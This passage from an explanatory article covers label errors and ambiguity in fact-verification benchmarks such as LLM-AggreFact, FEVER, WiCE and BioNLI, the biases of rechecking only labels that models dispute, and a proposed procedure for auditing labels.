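| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
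| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

With this many items, differences of less than about two points could be noise, so MiniCheck's exact rank of fifth after its fall means little. Its change from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 behind is more reliable. Removing the ambiguous items accounts for roughly two points of this roughly five-point change, because MiniCheck had matched their original labels more often than o1 had. The corrected labels account for the rest.

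Scores on the cleaned set have not risen much since, perhaps partly because the search missed some label errors. o1 reached 88.7 with nine worked examples in its prompt. *TriQua* (2026) reports an F1 of 87.6 for Qwen3.5-122B, a newer open-weight model, also with examples.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause:

| Kind | Share | Claim | What the passage contains |
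|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer | A famous photographer called only "Richardson" |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The betting company Paddy Power apologised for a tweet | A spokesperson's remark that it was a joke and "no offense was meant" |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The Araona language has the Spanish ñ | The phonetic symbol for that sound |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The average American man weighs around 198 pounds | An average of 197.9 pounds |

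The other 2.5% fit none of these. Benchmark makers could settle many such cases with a written rule before anyone starts labelling. A rule that allows rounding would make the claim about weight supported, and there seems to be little reason to want a different answer. The Paddy Power claim is harder to settle because people disagree about what counts as an apology.

Contextual ambiguity can also arise when annotators have information the verifier lacks. Thorne and colleagues give the example of the FEVER claim "David Beckham was with United." A sentence about Beckham's debut for Manchester United supports the claim only if "United" means that club. The annotators could easily tell because they knew which page the claim came from, but a verifier normally gets only the claim and the evidence.

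Models score badly on GrayFacts. With the original labels, o1 has a macro F1 of 9.4, far below guessing. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because benchmarks label borderline cases in different ways. How the items were selected probably matters more. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a model's verdict had differed from its label, and similar models' verdicts will tend to differ from it too, so a low score doesn't show that a verifier is weak.

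### Cleaning changes the label balance

In the published totals, supported items rise from 872 to 897 and unsupported items fall from 869 to 693. The two starting figures are slightly off, because the rows for the 14 benchmarks add up to 876 and 873, which matches the stated total of 1,749. Either way, the set began with nearly equal numbers of supported and unsupported items and ended up 56% supported.

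The supported group grew by 21 items, even though removing ambiguous items could only shrink it, so at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported". The news summaries in AggreFact-CNN changed most, with the number of unsupported items falling by 26, from 47 to 21. At most 12 of those 26 were removed as ambiguous, so the passages supported at least 14 of the 47 claims. This may help explain why verifiers seem so poor at catching unsupported claims in that dataset.

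Some annotators were evidently too strict, but the search was also more likely to find overly strict labels than overly lenient ones. The prompt told the four models to accept a claim if the document strongly implied it, and models that accept claims readily will mostly dispute "unsupported" labels. When the models were wrong, the most common reason (47% of cases) was that they had overlooked a detail in the claim. If all four overlook the same unsupported detail in a claim that annotators also wrongly accepted, nobody rechecks the label.

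### Errors that models share

Searching by disagreement can find a wrong label only if at least one model gets the item right. Adding models from other companies has limited benefit because their errors can also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it shares with them. The effect was especially strong for models from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

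The method also favours the models that do the flagging. If people recheck only the items on which a model disagrees with the label, every correction turns one of that model's apparent errors into a correct verdict, so its score can only rise. Seo and colleagues therefore left their four flagging models out of the ranking. This removes the most direct bias, but the ranking still includes o1, which comes from the same company as two of the four. The same problem arises in evaluating medical diagnostic tests, where retesting only the patients with conflicting results is called discrepancy analysis. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates.

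Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, also rechecked only disputed labels, but their experts saw neither the original label nor the models' label. In a sample of 160 labels from VitaminC, the models disagreed with 28, and the experts agreed with the models on 13, or 8.1% of the sample. Across the four datasets they sampled, they found that 6% to 21% of labels were wrong. Hiding the answers seems better than showing people a model's persuasive explanation, which may lead them to agree with the model.

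The corrections moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4 was one of the models that flagged labels for review, which explains part of its gain. The more informative change is that DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second to eighth. Nahum and colleagues had trained it on other items from the same datasets, with the original labels. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.80 after the corrections, which is consistent with it having learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

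Checking the labels that a verifier disagrees with is still a very efficient way to find errors if the verifier is good. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 2,468 page citations that an automatic procedure had labelled as wrong. Two people, working blind, checked every label that any tested system disagreed with. The label was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the researchers' own system disagreed, but in only 2.3% of those where only weaker systems did. The researchers also spot-checked 50 of the 1,554 labels that no system disagreed with. A sample of 50 can rule out a very high error rate but not a moderate one, because even if it contains no errors, the true rate could be almost 6%, or about 90 wrong labels.

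### What BioNLI's experts checked

Bastan and colleagues had biomedical graduate students check 50 of BioNLI's machine-generated claims, 25 from each of the two generation methods, though the paper mentions two experts in one place and only one in another. The students judged 88% of the freely generated claims and 84% of the constrained ones to be truly unsupported, or 86% overall. With only 50 claims, the true overall share could be from about 74% to 93%.

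The bigger problem is that such claims make up 123, or 1.7%, of the test set's unsupported claims. If 14% of them are mislabeled, that is about 17 wrong labels. Nobody checked the other 7,003, which came from the simple rules, and an error rate of 2% among those would add 140 wrong labels. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of BioNLI's label quality, although the paper's introduction can give that impression.

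BioNLI's supported claims were not checked either, but an earlier dataset whose abstracts and procedure it reuses provides some evidence about them. For *SuMe*, Bastan, Shankar and colleagues (2022) asked five biomedical experts whether the conclusions of 125 abstracts followed from the other sentences, and 15% of the conclusions required background knowledge. If the same is true of BioNLI, about 300 of its 2,000 supported test claims don't follow from the passage alone.

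Such a claim may be a case of knowledge ambiguity rather than a wrong label, because a biologist may find the missing step obvious. A verifier that follows the strict rule should still reject these claims, so its supported recall would be about 85% even if it made no mistakes. QwQ-32B's supported recall was close to that with the MiniCheck prompt, at 84.9%, and was higher when the prompt allowed previous knowledge. The match may be a coincidence, and an expert would have to read the rejected claims to find out.

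Conclusions can also overstate the results. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* examined 52 cancer trials that had failed to reach statistical significance. In 23 of the abstracts (44%), only the conclusions were misleading. Researchers whose trial has failed have more reason to exaggerate than biologists describing a pathway, so the rate in BioNLI is probably much lower. But these trials were published too, so publication doesn't guarantee that a conclusion matches the results.

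### Agreement and human accuracy

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how clear the labels are. Two common measures, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For FEVER, five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their kappa was 0.68. Given how common each label is, this means two annotators would agree on about 80% of claims.

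Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 finished items themselves and found four wrong labels, or less than 2%. That seems low next to the 80% agreement, possibly because they were checking existing labels and evidence, which makes it easy to miss evidence that the first annotator also missed. Regular annotators found only 72% of the evidence sentences that expert annotators found without time limits, so some claims labelled "not enough information" may well have evidence somewhere in Wikipedia.

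WiCE's alpha of 0.62 measures agreement between individual workers, and the majority vote of five should be more reliable. Some of the disagreement may also be between partial support and no support, which the strict rule merges. Kamoi and colleagues matched the label on 46 of 50 WiCE claims, or 92%, but with so few claims the true human accuracy could be between about 81% and 97%. The four mismatches could be their own mistakes or errors in the labels. A verifier that scores 94% on WiCE is therefore not clearly more accurate than people, and 92% is not a firm upper limit.

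### An audit for a small team

A random sample is the only way to estimate the overall error rate. The makers of *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), who corrected a benchmark by rechecking questions that a system had confidently answered "wrong", acknowledge that its overall error rate remains unknown for this reason. Two people could carry out the following audit in about a week:

1. Write down rules for rounding, incomplete names, common knowledge and partial support.
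2. Draw 100 supported and 100 unsupported items at random, with no more than one from each source. If the unsupported claims come from several methods, include some from each.
3. Have both people label every item from the claim and the full passage, without seeing the original label or any model's verdict. Let them mark an item as ambiguous and give the reason.
4. Discuss the disagreements. Items that remain debatable count as ambiguous, not as errors.
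5. Calculate the error rate for each label separately, then weight the two rates by label balance.
6. Run several verifiers on the rest of the benchmark and recheck the labels they dispute. Mix in some undisputed items so that the checkers can't assume that every label is suspect.

Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per item, and at that rate step 3 would take about 27 hours. With 100 items per label and an error rate of 7%, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Estimating a separate error rate for each label is worthwhile because the two labels can differ greatly in quality. Amatya and colleagues had people check 300 automatic labels, and the checkers confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

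The undisputed items in step 6 also let us estimate how many errors the models missed. Seo and colleagues' search left 1,405 items that nobody read. If a random sample of 100 of those had contained two wrong labels, we would estimate 28 more errors, which would raise the total from 117 to 145, or 8.3% of the collection.

A team with less time can relabel a small sample. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) had two new annotators relabel 50 claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. Auditing labels matters most for benchmarks that keep only items on which models fail, because wrong labels accumulate in them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image benchmarks filtered this way and found that about half of new models' errors were on items with wrong labels.

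A new version of the benchmark should include the corrected labels alongside the originals and mark the ambiguous items. Researchers can then score old and new verifiers on the same version, and report results on the ambiguous items separately instead of dropping them without comment.
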